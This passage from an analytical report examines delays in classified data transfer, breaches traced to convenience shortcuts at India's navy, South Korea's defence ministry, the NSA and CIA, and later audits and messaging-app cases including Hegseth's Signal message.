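According to DOT&E, the F-35 uses mission data files to recognise radars and other signals. A laboratory in Florida produces a set for each region, and with its early tools it needed several months to create, test and verify a new one. In a 2019 exercise, staff worked around the clock on an emergency update, then uploaded it to a system that sends the files to units electronically. An instant connection would have saved little of the several months needed for a new set, because most of the work came before the transfer.

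### Illustration: one agent and a queue

A simple model shows how a modest number of requests can produce long waits. Assume that one transfer agent can clear an average of 20 requests in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. The mean time from request to finished transfer, in working days, is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both quantities are requests per day. The numbers are invented for illustration.

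| Requests per day | Mean time, including the transfer itself | In working hours | Average number of unfinished requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 day | 48 minutes | 1 |
| 18 | 0.5 day | 4 hours | 9 |
| 19 | 1 day | 8 hours | 19 |

Going from 18 requests a day to 19 adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the mean turnaround time, because an agent who is nearly always busy has little time to catch up after a difficult file or a busy morning. Longer reviews can have the same effect. At 18 requests a day, an extra 76 seconds per request would cut the agent's capacity to 19 requests a day and double the mean turnaround time to a full day.

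The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that the work per request also varies at random, with many short jobs and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the agent handles requests in order, that nobody gives up waiting, and that the office has run this way for a long time. If every transfer took exactly 24 minutes, the mean time at 19 requests would fall to about half a day. In a real office, requests probably come in bursts before an exercise or a deadline, which would make the waits longer.

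Absences also cause delays. If 18 requests arrive each day and the agent is away for one day, a backlog of 18 builds up. The agent can clear only two more requests a day than arrive, so catching up takes about nine working days. During that time, a technician with a memory stick is strongly tempted to use it rather than wait.

At 19 requests a day, adding a second agent to share the same queue would cut the mean time per request from eight hours to about 31 minutes, including 24 minutes for the transfer itself. This assumes that each agent can handle requests alone. If every request is for a downward transfer, and the second agent has to attend each one as the required second person, the office still completes only one transfer at a time.

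### The security case for slow review

If a reviewer holds back a harmless report, the analyst can explain the problem and try again the next day, but nobody can reliably get back a released report that identifies an informant. It is reasonable to accept many small delays to prevent a few such releases, although delaying a warning to troops already on the road can also lead to deaths.

Slow review also limits how much data anyone can take. If Manning had needed to request each of the roughly 260,000 State Department cables separately, and an agent could clear 20 a day, the transfer would have taken 13,000 working days, or roughly 50 years. Burning discs without review has no such limit. A fast automatic connection also removes it, so the connection needs strict limits on volume. Adam calls cross-domain solutions high-value targets and lists data theft, malicious insiders and accidental release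 among the threats to them.

Past mistakes are another reason for careful review. DCSA says careless methods, shortcuts and untrained users have compromised information vital to national security. It doesn't list or count the cases, so the warning is less useful for deciding how much checking is enough.

These arguments justify the time a person spends examining a file, but not the time the file waits in a queue. An office can shorten the queue without weakening the review by training more agents. But each new agent is another person who can copy data off a classified system, which is why the NSA tried to reduce how many it had after Snowden. An office with one overworked agent faces less risk from agents but more from other staff, who have more reason to avoid the approved route. Nobody can work out the best number of agents without figures for waits and violations in the same offices.

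### Shared services and software delivery

Offices that use shared transfer services avoid much of the approval work. DISA runs some of these services, and Adam notes that cloud companies under government contract now run some too. Under Instruction 8540.01, a new customer can join a service without another risk decision if the service needs no changes. An office that wants to send ordinary documents might therefore not have to buy, test and patch its own equipment.

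A shared transfer service helps only with the types of data and routes it is already approved to handle. If a new sensor produces an unusual format, the filters must be changed and reviewed again. Many organisations also come to depend on the same equipment. The Department of Defense requires at least 12 months' notice before a shared service closes, which suggests how long customers may need to find a replacement.

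The instruction allows another shortcut for identical equipment that many units need, such as a cross-domain solution in a type of vehicle. After the first one has passed the full process, the working group can authorise a fixed number of copies. The owner has to prove that the copies are identical and track where each one is. This suits a fleet of vehicles much better than a group of offices with different networks.

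Software updates are a good candidate for automation because they mostly move from less classified networks to more classified ones. A development team could build, test and sign an update on the less classified network, then send it through a one-way link. The classified system would check the signature and install the update. A valid signature shows that nobody altered the package after the team signed it, but it won't reveal malicious code added before signing. The same limit applies to other large files that people can't read, including the AI models that companies now install on classified systems.

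The F-35 programme's move to frequent software updates faced two obstacles that a faster link to the squadrons would not have removed. In September 2019 the programme dropped two large planned releases of ALIS in favour of smaller, more frequent ones. An Air Force software team was also trying to develop, test and release applications almost continuously. DOT&E warned that frequent releases would need a realistic test environment, which the programme lacked. One of the cancelled releases was also due to include fixes for cybersecurity flaws, and DOT&E didn't know how the programme would now deliver them.

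By then the department had decided to replace ALIS. In 2020 GAO reported that the department hadn't settled how much of the new system would run in the cloud and how much on servers at each squadron. Public evidence on the aircraft has since become harder to get. According to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*, the Pentagon withheld GAO's June 2026 report on F-35 production and modernisation because it contained sensitive unclassified information.

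### Classification by AI in 2026

A file may have to wait for review only because someone classified it unnecessarily. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), Air Force software meant to reduce unnecessary classification. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the department would begin a small deployment within six months. By 24 November the department was rolling it out, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

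In his memo, Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data in separate systems. An Air Force notice in August had described hundreds of officials making classification decisions with archaic programs, which led to frequent errors and over-classification. It also mentioned a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, the initial decisions about what kinds of information are secret.

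This could help a transfer agent indirectly. A reviewer with one clear, current set of rules can decide more quickly whether the report on roads contains anything secret, and fewer harmless documents would need a downward review. But ACME doesn't replace the malware scan, the search for hidden data or the second person. The paper backlog is also separate from the queue of files waiting to cross between networks. Lawrence gives no target for reducing transfer times.

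Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over-classification and under-classification. He also warned that it could make mistakes faster than people do, and that an adversary might piece together a secret from separately released fragments. DCSA's reviewers have to look for that danger among the files on a single disc, but it is much harder to spot across thousands of documents released by different offices over several months.

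## Breaches through links and media that staff used for convenience, 2010 to 2017

Long waits for a transfer agent explain why someone might use a memory stick, but the evidence of damage comes from four cases, at India's navy, South Korea's defence ministry, the NSA and the CIA. In each, investigators or officials traced a loss, or a feared loss, to the way people worked. Officials named USB drives as the route only in the Indian case. In South Korea, somebody had connected two networks that should have been separate. An NSA developer took his work home, and the thief at the CIA worked among colleagues with loose security habits.

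### Forbidden drives at Visakhapatnam

India's Eastern Naval Command in Visakhapatnam was overseeing trials of INS Arihant, the country's first nuclear missile submarine, when malware got into its computers. The navy kept sensitive data on standalone computers that had no internet connection and were not supposed to have ports, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. It also banned memory sticks. People used them anyway, presumably because there was no other quick way to move files on or off a standalone computer.

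The malware reportedly sent naval data to internet addresses in China. If so, somebody must first have carried the data on a drive to a second computer that was online.

The infection itself is well supported. According to Naval Technology, a spokesman told the BBC that computers in and around the command's headquarters had caught the malware through USB drives. UPI's *Indian navy investigates cyberattacks* (2012), relying on the Indian Express newspaper, dated the discovery to the beginning of 2012. A naval board of inquiry was believed to have blamed at least six mid-level officers for breaches of security procedure that could have allowed the attack. Officials said it was "premature at this stage" to discuss how sensitive the data was.

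The government then gave a different account. Parliament of India records show that members asked whether Chinese hackers had planted bugs in the command's computers. PTI's *Naval computer network hacked, no system compromised* (2012) reports the written answer that Defence Minister A. K. Antony gave the upper house on 22 August 2012. He said intelligence reports in November 2011 had warned of a "probable compromise" at Visakhapatnam, but that "none of these computers was found to be compromised". He called it the only attempted hack of a defence computer noticed in three years.

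Antony and the naval spokesman can both be right only if "compromised" meant that secrets had leaked. A computer can carry malware without having sent anything, and the navy could have punished officers for using forbidden drives whether or not they lost any data. It is reasonably certain that officers used the drives and that computers were infected, but the theft of submarine secrets remains a press allegation that the minister denied. The case against China is weaker still, because the address that data was sent to doesn't identify who collected it.

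Nobody has published the date of the first infection, so the time to detection is unknown. If Antony's and UPI's dates are both correct, the warning came from intelligence reports some weeks before the navy confirmed the problem on its own machines.

### A connection left in a South Korean data centre

South Korea's military keeps an internal network separate from the internet. In 2016, hackers got from the internet into that network at the Defense Integrated Data Center, which brings together information from the army, navy and air force. Gamel (2016), in the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes, called it the first such breach of the military's intranet.

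*Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*, by Choi, reports that military prosecutors concluded the hackers began with the company that supplied the ministry's antivirus software. What they learned there helped them get into a server on the ministry's internet-connected network that relayed antivirus updates. Such a server is valuable to an attacker because many computers accept files from it. The hackers used it to infect internet-connected machines, and they reached the closed network because someone had mistakenly linked that network to the internet during maintenance, investigators said in a New York Times report carried by the Greek news site Proto Thema (2017).

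Who made the link is less clear. SBS News' *North Korea 'hacked' Seoul's plans to kill Kim Jong-un* cites Rhee Cheol-hee, a governing-party member of the National Assembly's defence committee, who had spoken to unnamed defence officials. He said that a connector between the two networks had stayed in place after maintenance work, and he called this "a simple mistake". The military news site SOFREP blamed a maintenance contractor, but it is a weak source and named nobody.

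The government also blamed contractors, and in October 2017 it sued the antivirus supplier and the company that had built the military network for 5 billion won, then a little over $4 million. It claimed that they had connected servers on the two networks instead of building the networks separately, and that they had not reported an earlier North Korean hack after the police told them about it. The Seoul Central District Court rejected the claim in August 2020. The ruling left the government without a judgment that the companies had connected the networks, though it doesn't prove that they played no part.

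Choe and Lee (2021), in *Analysis of vulnerabilities and Breaches in a network separation environment*, list the case as an attack on a weakness in the ministry's product for linking separated networks. If so, the breach crossed an approved link rather than a forgotten connector. The short paper doesn't reconcile the two versions. Rhee's version fits better with what the investigators said about maintenance.

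If Rhee is right, the task was to get a new data centre working on a network designed to have no outside connections. A temporary connection would have avoided the need to carry software and updates in by hand. The damage came from leaving the connection in place, but this motive for attaching it is a guess, because the published accounts say that someone failed to remove it and don't explain why it was made.

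The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the connection had lasted more than a year, but no official finding confirms this. Choe and Lee date the intrusion itself to the seven weeks from 4 August to 22 September 2016, and the military's cyber command took the affected server off the network in October. The longer period matters more for prevention. For perhaps a year before anything was stolen, anyone who traced the cables or tested whether the closed network could reach the internet would have found the fault.

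The malware reached 3,200 computers, including one that the defence minister, Han Min-koo, used. Rhee said the hackers took 235 gigabytes of data, while Choe and Lee put the figure at more than 170. The stolen files included Operational Plan 5015, the current US and South Korean plan for all-out war with the North, according to Yonhap's *North Korea stole classified data*. Rhee said the hackers also took contingency plans for special forces, reports to allied commanders, and information on military facilities and power plants. The defence ministry admitted only to losing "some classified information", according to Choe's *North Korean Hackers Stole U.S.-South Korean War Plans, Lawmaker Says* (New York Times, 2017).

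Rhee passed on an assurance from defence officials that none of the stolen material was of the highest importance. It is hard to see how they could know, because a year after the theft the ministry still could not identify the contents of 182 of the 235 gigabytes. Rhee also thought that officials had probably not classified some of the plans properly, so a low classification would have been weak evidence that a document was unimportant.

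The prosecutors attributed the attack to North Korea because some of the addresses were in the Shenyang area of China, which North Korean hackers had used before, and because the malware resembled theirs. North Korea denied responsibility.

An earlier South Korean case shows that a file can cross between two networks that are not connected at the same time. An officer had a computer that he could switch between the restricted intranet and the internet. Army Technology reported that he switched it without removing a USB device, and that hackers may have taken a summary of US and South Korean war plans from the device. Using one computer for both networks saves desk space and money, but keeping them separate then depends on the user removing the drive before every switch.

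Choe and Lee conclude that breaches of separated networks are a problem of management, not of the separation technology. They trace many breaches to the crossing points that any organisation must create to move data, and to the exceptions it makes for particular transfers. They recommend checking regularly for places where the networks connect.

### Nghia Pho's work at home

Nghia Hoang Pho was a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign computers. From 2010 to March 2015, he took classified material, on paper and in digital form, to his home in Maryland and kept it in several places around the house. Some of it was Top Secret. He admitted in his plea agreement that he knew he had no permission to remove it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2018).

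Pho said at his sentencing that he had taken the material so that he could work from home, according to Associated Press' *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018). He could lawfully do this work only at the office. He had told the judge in a letter that his difficulty with English and his limited social skills made it hard for him to get good performance reviews. He hoped that extra work would improve them and let him retire on a higher pay grade, Packet Storm's *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools* reported.

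Pho was asking for a short sentence and had every reason to offer an innocent motive, but the judge, George L. Russell III, found no proof of malicious intent, FindLaw noted. Prosecutors charged Pho with keeping the material, not with passing it to anyone. The contract employee at Los Alamos whose lawyer gave a similar explanation pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, whereas Pho received five and a half years in prison. Prosecutors had asked for eight years, citing irreparable harm to national security, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA employee sentenced to 66 months for taking home classified info*.

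The harm was the possible exposure of the files at Pho's home. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) reported that someone broke into his home computer on 4 October 2014, after he installed what appeared to be a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, and that Russian state hackers took NSA hacking tools from it. This is a press account, not a court finding. Packet Storm noted that neither the NSA nor the Justice Department had publicly tied Pho to the wider reports about stolen tools.

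There was no public finding that the material was stolen, but Sophos wrote that its removal forced the NSA to abandon years of work on collecting signals. An agency that can't rule out a copy in foreign hands has to treat its tools as exposed, even if no one has stolen them.

Pho took materials home for about five years, including nearly two after Snowden's disclosures, when the NSA was supposedly tightening its control over who could copy data. Some of what he took was paper, which restrictions on USB ports would not have stopped. "We wouldn't be here if he'd just left the materials in the office," Russell said. That is true, but an agency with thousands of employees can expect a few to take materials home, and bag searches or an earlier conversation with Pho about his reviews might have greatly reduced the damage.

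### The CIA's hacking-tools unit

The worst loss came from a deliberate theft, made easy by practices adopted for convenience. On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools, which it called "Vault 7", from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. An internal task force reported on the theft that October. Part of its report is public because prosecutors used a redacted excerpt as trial evidence and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained it from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

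The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) assessed that an employee stole the data in spring 2016, and estimated the amount at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because DevLAN, the network that held the tools, had no software to record what its users did. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks about a year after it happened.

DevLAN was a software development network, separate from the agency's main one. The task force found that its users shared administrator passwords, that most of the sensitive tools were open to people who didn't need them, and that old data stayed available indefinitely. It also found "no effective removable media controls". Each of these habits saves developers some trouble, such as waiting for an administrator to log in or asking a colleague for last year's code.

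DevLAN had security accreditation and met every CIA requirement in force at the time, so none of this evaded a rule. For years the agency had let individual missions run their own computer systems outside the control of its central IT staff for the sake of "mission functionality and speed". The task force called this "shadow IT" and accepted that it often met a real need. But the people who wanted the work done quickly also decided how strict their own security should be, and no single officer had the power to overrule them.

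The released pages do not describe how the files left the network, so they do not prove that the thief exploited the lack of media controls, though he could have. In July 2022 a federal jury in New York convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA developer, of taking the files and sending them to WikiLeaks. Sharing passwords did not make his colleagues accomplices, just as burning discs did not make accomplices of the analysts who worked beside Manning.

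The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have DevLAN's Gold folder, which held the finished versions of the tools. WikiLeaks had published older code from elsewhere on the network, although Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. Gold was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. If the task force was right, fairly ordinary precautions protected the most valuable files on a badly run network, presumably without stopping the developers from doing their jobs.

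The investigators wanted the CIA to distinguish "smart risks" from cases where "operational shortcuts or waivers create unwarranted risk", but did not propose ending all exceptions. In June 2020, CIA spokesman Tim Barrett would not comment on the report but told SecurityWeek that the agency worked to adopt the best available technology.

### Malware that depends on carried drives

A 2021 survey by ESET, a Slovak security company, gives a better idea of how often attackers on isolated networks depend on somebody carrying a drive than these cases, which involve only four organisations and several routes. ESET examined 17 sets of spying tools designed for air-gapped networks, which researchers had discovered over 15 years, four of them in 2020. All 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows computers, SecurityWeek reported.

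ESET's selection criteria make it less surprising that all 17 cases relied on USB drives. ESET counted only malware whose parts worked together to create a covert, offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker. Such a channel usually depends on a storage device that somebody carries. The finding is still notable because that device could also be a disc or memory card, which people found less convenient than a USB drive.

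The same definition leaves out most of the breaches described above. The hackers in the South Korean breach used a live connection instead of a drive, Pho took his files home, and the thief at the CIA was an insider. ESET's figure therefore doesn't show that all breaches of isolated networks begin with a USB drive. It also counts malware families rather than attacks, so a family that infected a single office counts as much as one that spread around the world.

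It also doesn't show why anyone plugged in the drive. Whoever did it could have been a technician avoiding a queue, an accomplice, or someone following every instruction and using an approved drive. Approved drives carried malware at Creech Air Force Base in 2011.

Attackers continued to use the method after the survey. In 2024, sixteen years after agent.btz, ESET described GoldenJackal, a spying group that had used USB drives to get into European governments' air-gapped systems and steal information at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. Nobody has established whom the group works for, though researchers suspect a state.

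Alexis Dorais-Joncas, an ESET researcher, said that air gaps do not stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits". The two problems are connected, because if the approved way to bring in updates is slow, administrators will either fall behind or find a faster one. ESET recommends keeping security software on the isolated computers up to date, but in South Korea the attackers came in through the server that distributed antivirus updates.

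### Shortcuts that never become cases

Each of these breaches became public because somebody outside the organisation had a reason to reveal it. A newspaper reported the Indian infection, and a lawmaker disclosed the extent of the South Korean loss. Pho's habits became known through his prosecution. WikiLeaks announced the CIA theft, and the agency's own report became public only in part, through a trial and a senator.

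Shortcuts that do no harm don't become public in the same way. Suppose that staff at a ministry use forbidden drives 10,000 times in a year and one use causes a breach. The public hears only about the breach and may conclude that using such a drive is nearly always disastrous, when the real rate was one in 10,000. The headline would have been the same if staff had used the drives only ten times, a rate of one in ten. The published cases prove that convenience can lead to serious losses, but a security officer can't use them to estimate how likely the next memory stick is to cause one.

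Undetected thefts bias the known cases in the other direction. The CIA's investigators admitted that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead of a publisher, "we might still be unaware of the loss". They thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. Spies avoid publicity, so the known cases probably include too many leakers and careless employees and too few successful foreign agents. ESET's survey has a similar gap because it could include only malware that someone had found.

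Better figures would require counting shortcuts as well as losses. The deployed Air Force unit's tally of forbidden USB connections covered some of these shortcuts. Audits can help fill the gap because auditors also visit offices where nothing has gone wrong yet.

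## Audits, private devices and messaging apps, 2018 to 2026

Between February and October 2018, auditors from the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) visited five of the 104 sites that held technical information about the US ballistic missile defence system, such as engineering drawings and source code. Congress had required the audit after the director of the Missile Defense Agency testified about threats to this data. The auditors could see how staff handled removable media in ordinary working conditions because they were not investigating a known theft.

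DoD OIG's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018) found that staff at three of the five sites it examined did not properly protect or monitor data on removable media. The auditors did not choose the sites at random, so the same proportion may not hold across all 104. They examined only classified networks because the department kept no missile defense information on unclassified ones. The Pentagon removed the names of the sites and networks before releasing the findings.

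### Unencrypted disks and unmonitored copying

One security manager told the auditors that staff encrypted less than 1% of the controlled unclassified information on removable media, which isn't secret but which law or policy still requires them to protect. The manager blamed old systems that couldn't handle encryption, a lack of money for software, and software that didn't always match the department's own. Officials elsewhere said they didn't know of any requirement or any way to encrypt removable media. The Air Force had developed an encryption tool in 2009, and every part of the department had been able to use it since 2013.

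Encryption does little to stop an authorised user from stealing files by copying them, so an organisation needs to know who is copying and how much. Administrators told the auditors that they could not record how much data people downloaded to removable media. A national directive already required agencies to log such copying and trace it to individual users. One organisation said it planned to buy monitoring software, but it had no written plan or date.

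The auditors also recommended a process for identifying who could use removable media, which suggests that the sites had no adequate one. Under SIPRNet's write-disable rule, inspectors are supposed to check for a list of these people. Without the names of the networks, outsiders can't tell whether anyone broke that rule. But eight years after Manning copied her files, some sites with missile defence secrets still could not have used their own records to spot someone copying an unusually large amount of data. None of the five officials who received recommendations commented on the draft.

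### Temporary access that lasted seven years

Some other problems at these sites began as ways to let people start work. One organisation allowed new users to log in with only a password for up to 14 business days, because they needed the network before their identity cards were set up for it. The auditors found 34 people who had kept using passwords past the limit, some for up to seven years. An administrator corrected 33 of the accounts during the audit but couldn't explain why nobody had done so earlier.

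At one laboratory, people waited up to eight weeks for the network access they needed to log in securely. The deputy chief information officer hadn't known about the delay and thought access should take a few days. After he intervened, the wait fell to about a week, so much of the delay evidently had nothing to do with security. These were delays in opening accounts, not in transferring files, but this is a rare case with published wait times from before and after an attempt to shorten them.

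In another data centre, the auditors found a server rack unlocked despite a sign saying its door must stay locked. Technicians had been repairing a server and hadn't told the assistant security manager when they finished. Nobody reported any harm, but this is the same kind of lapse as leaving a maintenance connection in place, which apparently let hackers into South Korea's military network.

The auditors also tested whether administrators could show why each user needed access. They took samples from five networks:

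| Users on the network | Users checked | Problem with the access request forms |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 33 | No forms for any of them |
| 8,117 | 44 | No forms for 23, and no adequate justification for one other |
| 250 | 65 | No forms for 22 |
| 575 | 44 | Incomplete forms, which staff later corrected for 43 |
| 2 | 2 | No justification on either form |

All five networks failed. A network passed only if its sample had no errors, which would give the auditors 90% confidence that the error rate among all its users was below 5%. If exactly 5% of users on a large network had defective forms, a random sample of 44 would contain none of them about one time in ten.

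On the largest network, forms were missing for 23 of the 44 users sampled. If the sample was random, this suggests that roughly 3,100 to 5,400 of the 8,117 users had none. Many of those users probably needed access, but an administrator without the forms can't easily tell them apart from people who changed jobs years ago.

### SIPRNet at six bases

The DoD inspector general's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) examines whether the Army, Navy and Air Force had fixed problems that earlier audits found with access to SIPRNet. It covers six bases, two from each service, including Fort Hood in Texas and Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia. Officials had not corrected the problems and still had no process for checking that access forms were complete or that users had taken their annual security training.

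The full findings are classified, and the public summary has no counts and no mention of removable media. The summary is evidence that administrative failures persisted after inspectors pointed them out, but not that anyone was copying files improperly.

The inspector general began a wider audit of classified information in the Army National Guard in April 2024, then ended it the following January and started a narrower one covering only the Guard's SIPRNet. DoD OIG's *Termination of the Audit of the Army National Guard's Protection* (2025) attributes the change to differences in requirements, controls and procedures across the classified networks. These differences also create a difficulty for anyone moving files between two of those networks, since a procedure that meets the rules on one may not meet them on the other. The termination was not a finding that the Guard's security was poor.

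### FBI drives waiting for destruction

Organisations also have to control removable media after people finish using them. The Justice Department inspector general's *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Inventory Management* (2024), a memo sent to the FBI's director on 21 August 2024, describes weaknesses in how the bureau tracked and disposed of electronic storage media. Auditors had noticed the weaknesses while examining an FBI contract.

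CPO Magazine's *DOJ Audit Criticizes FBI Data Handling* describes how the FBI lost track of the drives in its records. FBI offices put classification labels on computers but not on thumb drives or internal hard drives. To save money, they often removed a hard drive and shipped it to a central facility without the computer. The facility destroyed labelled items first and then gave priority to bulky ones. It therefore gave empty computers priority, while an unlabelled drive from a Top Secret computer could sit on a pallet for up to two years.

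The building also handled mail and other less sensitive work, and 395 people had access to it, including 63 contractors from 17 companies. A supervisor and a contractor confirmed they could not tell whether anybody had taken a drive from the pallets or read one. The auditors reported no theft, but the FBI had no inventory that would have revealed a loss. Los Alamos had the opposite problem in 2004, when managers spent months on two disks that existed only in the inventory. The FBI promised locked cages and a new policy on tracking and labelling.

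### Approved phones for classified work

Letting people read classified information remotely can reduce the use of disks. The department issues some staff with commercial phones and tablets that connect to classified networks through two layers of encryption. The safest type stores no files, like the diskless workstations that the energy secretary proposed in 2004. Staff may use these devices outside secure rooms only when the mission requires it.

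DoD OIG's *Audit of Cybersecurity of DoD Classified Mobile Devices* (2024) covers programmes at DISA, US European Command and two parts of US Special Operations Command. All of them had gaps in their controls, though the Pentagon withheld many of the details. The published findings include incomplete or inaccurate inventories, training that omitted required subjects, and security incident plans that managers hadn't reviewed each year. The auditors began in August 2021, collected updated evidence as late as May 2024, and published in December 2024.

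They traced the problems partly to March 2020, when the pandemic sent staff home and demand for the devices rose faster than managers could handle. Of the audit's 40 recommendations, 19 were unresolved at publication. Special Operations Command accounted for 14 of those because it hadn't replied.

The auditors wanted the organisations to take back devices from anyone who no longer had a valid need for them. This is sensible, since every forgotten phone is another way into a classified network. But a manager should also find out how the person will do the same work afterwards, because an official who has to return an approved phone still has a private one and may use it instead.

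### Unclassified email and a hidden satellite dish

People can avoid a classified network by discussing its contents somewhere else. In June 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general published a review of how the FBI had investigated Hillary Clinton's use of a private email server. The review described State Department officials discussing urgent classified matters by unclassified email. A write-disable setting can't prevent this, because the sender doesn't copy a file but types information they already know into a machine connected to the internet.

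In 2023, as the Navy ship USS Manchester prepared to deploy to the western Pacific, its senior enlisted leader, Grisel Marrero, and other chiefs installed an unapproved dish for Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service. The connection did not cross into a classified system. The chiefs used it for personal purposes, including checking sports scores, texting home and streaming films, according to *How Navy chiefs conspired to get themselves illegal warship Wi-Fi* (2024) by Navy Times, which obtained the Navy's investigation. KPBS (2024), a San Diego broadcaster that published the investigation file, reported that 17 chiefs were involved.

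The Navy restricts internet access at sea to save bandwidth for operations and protect against cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2024). The chiefs kept their network from the rest of the crew and disguised it as a printer. Marrero also lied to her commanding officer about it. The scheme ended when someone discovered the dish four months into the deployment.

The War Zone's *The Story Of Sailors Secretly Installing Starlink On Their Littoral Combat Ship* quotes Navy investigators, who called the installation "a serious risk to mission, operational security, and information security". A sailor without access to classified files can still give away a ship's movements in a message home. The Navy removed Marrero from her post, and a court-martial convicted her in 2024. She had a background in naval intelligence and a master's degree with a concentration in information security, so she probably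 understood the risks.

### Pete Hegseth's Signal message

On the evening of 14 March 2025, the head of US Central Command used SIPRNet to email Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office the plan for the next day's strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. He marked the email Secret. At 11:44 the next morning, two hours before the strikes began, Hegseth sent details of the plan from his personal phone to a group on Signal, a commercial encrypted messaging app. The details included aircraft types, launch times and strike times. The group's 19 members included the editor of The Atlantic magazine, who had been added by mistake.

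DoD OIG (2025) compared the message with the email and concluded that Hegseth had largely restated the email. Both contained the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC", meaning that operational security was intact. Hegseth had taken the details out of SIPRNet without a disk or cable, by reading them and entering them into his phone.

Hegseth spent that day in a temporary secure room at his home, with two aides and several means of secure communication. Earlier in the Signal chat, the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had told members to look for a document in their "high side inboxes", so he evidently expected them to have classified email. A slow approved route therefore doesn't explain the use of Signal, which was probably more convenient because it reached everyone at once on the phones they carried.

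Hegseth declined an interview but sent the inspectors a written statement in July 2025. He wrote that he had taken "non-specific general details" from the email and decided, in his sole discretion, that they were either unclassified or safe to declassify. The inspectors accepted that a defence secretary has this authority. They did not conclude that he had unlawfully disclosed classified information, or try to determine whether anyone had committed a crime. But in April, a Central Command official had told them that the information in the emails was still Secret and that, as far as the official knew, nobody had asked to declassify it.

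The inspectors found that Hegseth had broken the department's instruction on electronic messaging, which prohibits using personal devices and unapproved apps for information it has not cleared for public release, whether or not that information is classified. They also found that he and his office had failed to keep the messages as official records. The group's messages were at first set to delete after a week, and the one with the strike details was gone by the time staff took screenshots on 27 March, although some later messages survived. A department lawyer argued that the screenshots were taken within the 20 days the law allows, and blamed the missing messages on Hegseth's travel schedule and a timer someone else had set. The inspectors had to rely partly on The Atlantic's copy of the messages.

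The inspectors judged that the message had put the mission and American pilots at risk, because the Houthis could have moved people or prepared for the aircraft if they had seen it. This did not happen, and Hegseth maintained that he had sent no details that would endanger troops. His spokesman called the findings a "TOTAL exoneration", but Defense One (2025) rejected that claim, quoting the inspectors' conclusion that Hegseth had broken the messaging rules. That conclusion contradicts the spokesman, but the findings do not prove that Hegseth illegally leaked secrets.

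### The internet line and the phone cable

In April 2025 the Associated Press reported that Hegseth had an internet connection in his office that bypassed the Pentagon's security filters. Two unnamed people told the AP that he used the line for Signal on a personal computer. Scripps News carried the story as *Hegseth had an unsecured internet line set up in his office*, and two sources confirmed it to ABC News. ABC News' *Hegseth used Signal app connected to 'dirty line' on personal computer* (2025) describes a "dirty line" as a commercial connection to websites that people can't reach from the Pentagon's own networks.

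DoD OIG inspectors found that communications staff, at the request of Hegseth's military assistant, had connected a keyboard, mouse and monitor in his secure office by cable to his personal phone, which stayed outside. He could then read and control the phone from the office, where rules forbade personal phones. Staff installed the system on 27 February 2025, and officials removed it by late April. The inspectors could not examine it in use, so they could not determine whether it met the security requirements.

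Hegseth said he had wanted to receive non-official communications more easily during the day, and his staff had found a compliant way to do it. He also denied ever having unsecured connections installed in his government computer, but the press reports concerned a personal computer, so his denial doesn't fully address them. The phone cable is well established, but the separate internet line remains an allegation from unnamed sources. Neither account describes a connection to a classified network.

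Eight officials told the inspectors that Hegseth had used Signal for official business on other occasions. One said Hegseth had posted the same strike details in a second group, which included people from outside the department. The inspectors could not verify this because Hegseth would not give them access to his phone.

### Seven earlier reports on private apps

The inspectors made no recommendation about Hegseth's own conduct because they considered it "only one instance of a larger, DoD-wide issue". DoD OIG's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), a companion review published the same day, supports that view by summarising seven reports from 2021 to 2024 in which the inspectors had found staff using private devices or unapproved apps for official business.

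In several of those cases, the department had not given people what they needed. When staff began working from home in 2020, some used personal laptops, printers and unauthorised video apps because their organisations were unprepared. Commands that worked with foreign militaries during the pandemic found that the approved tools did not meet all their needs and that some partners had trouble using them. In Romania, Air Force personnel sent official information about weapons shipments to Ukraine through personal devices and outside messaging services. Their command had not given them suitable equipment or guidance on which parts of the mission were classified.

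Brett Goldstein, director of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology unit, had a weaker excuse. Inspectors concluded in 2021 that he had regularly used an unauthorised messaging app for official business and condoned its use by his staff. Four of his 11 subordinates described a perception that people used the app to avoid rules on keeping records and releasing them to the public. That perception doesn't prove the motive, but if it was correct, a faster official app would not help, because people who want to leave no record would avoid that app too.

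Seven reports on different units over several years are good evidence that the conduct recurred. They can't show how common it was, because the inspectors selected them for containing violations. Even if the problem was widespread, the cases differed. The inspectors have closed all three recommendations from Romania, including the one to supply proper equipment. More equipment would probably not have changed Hegseth's choice, because he already had the proper equipment.

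### Training, tools and an unanswered question

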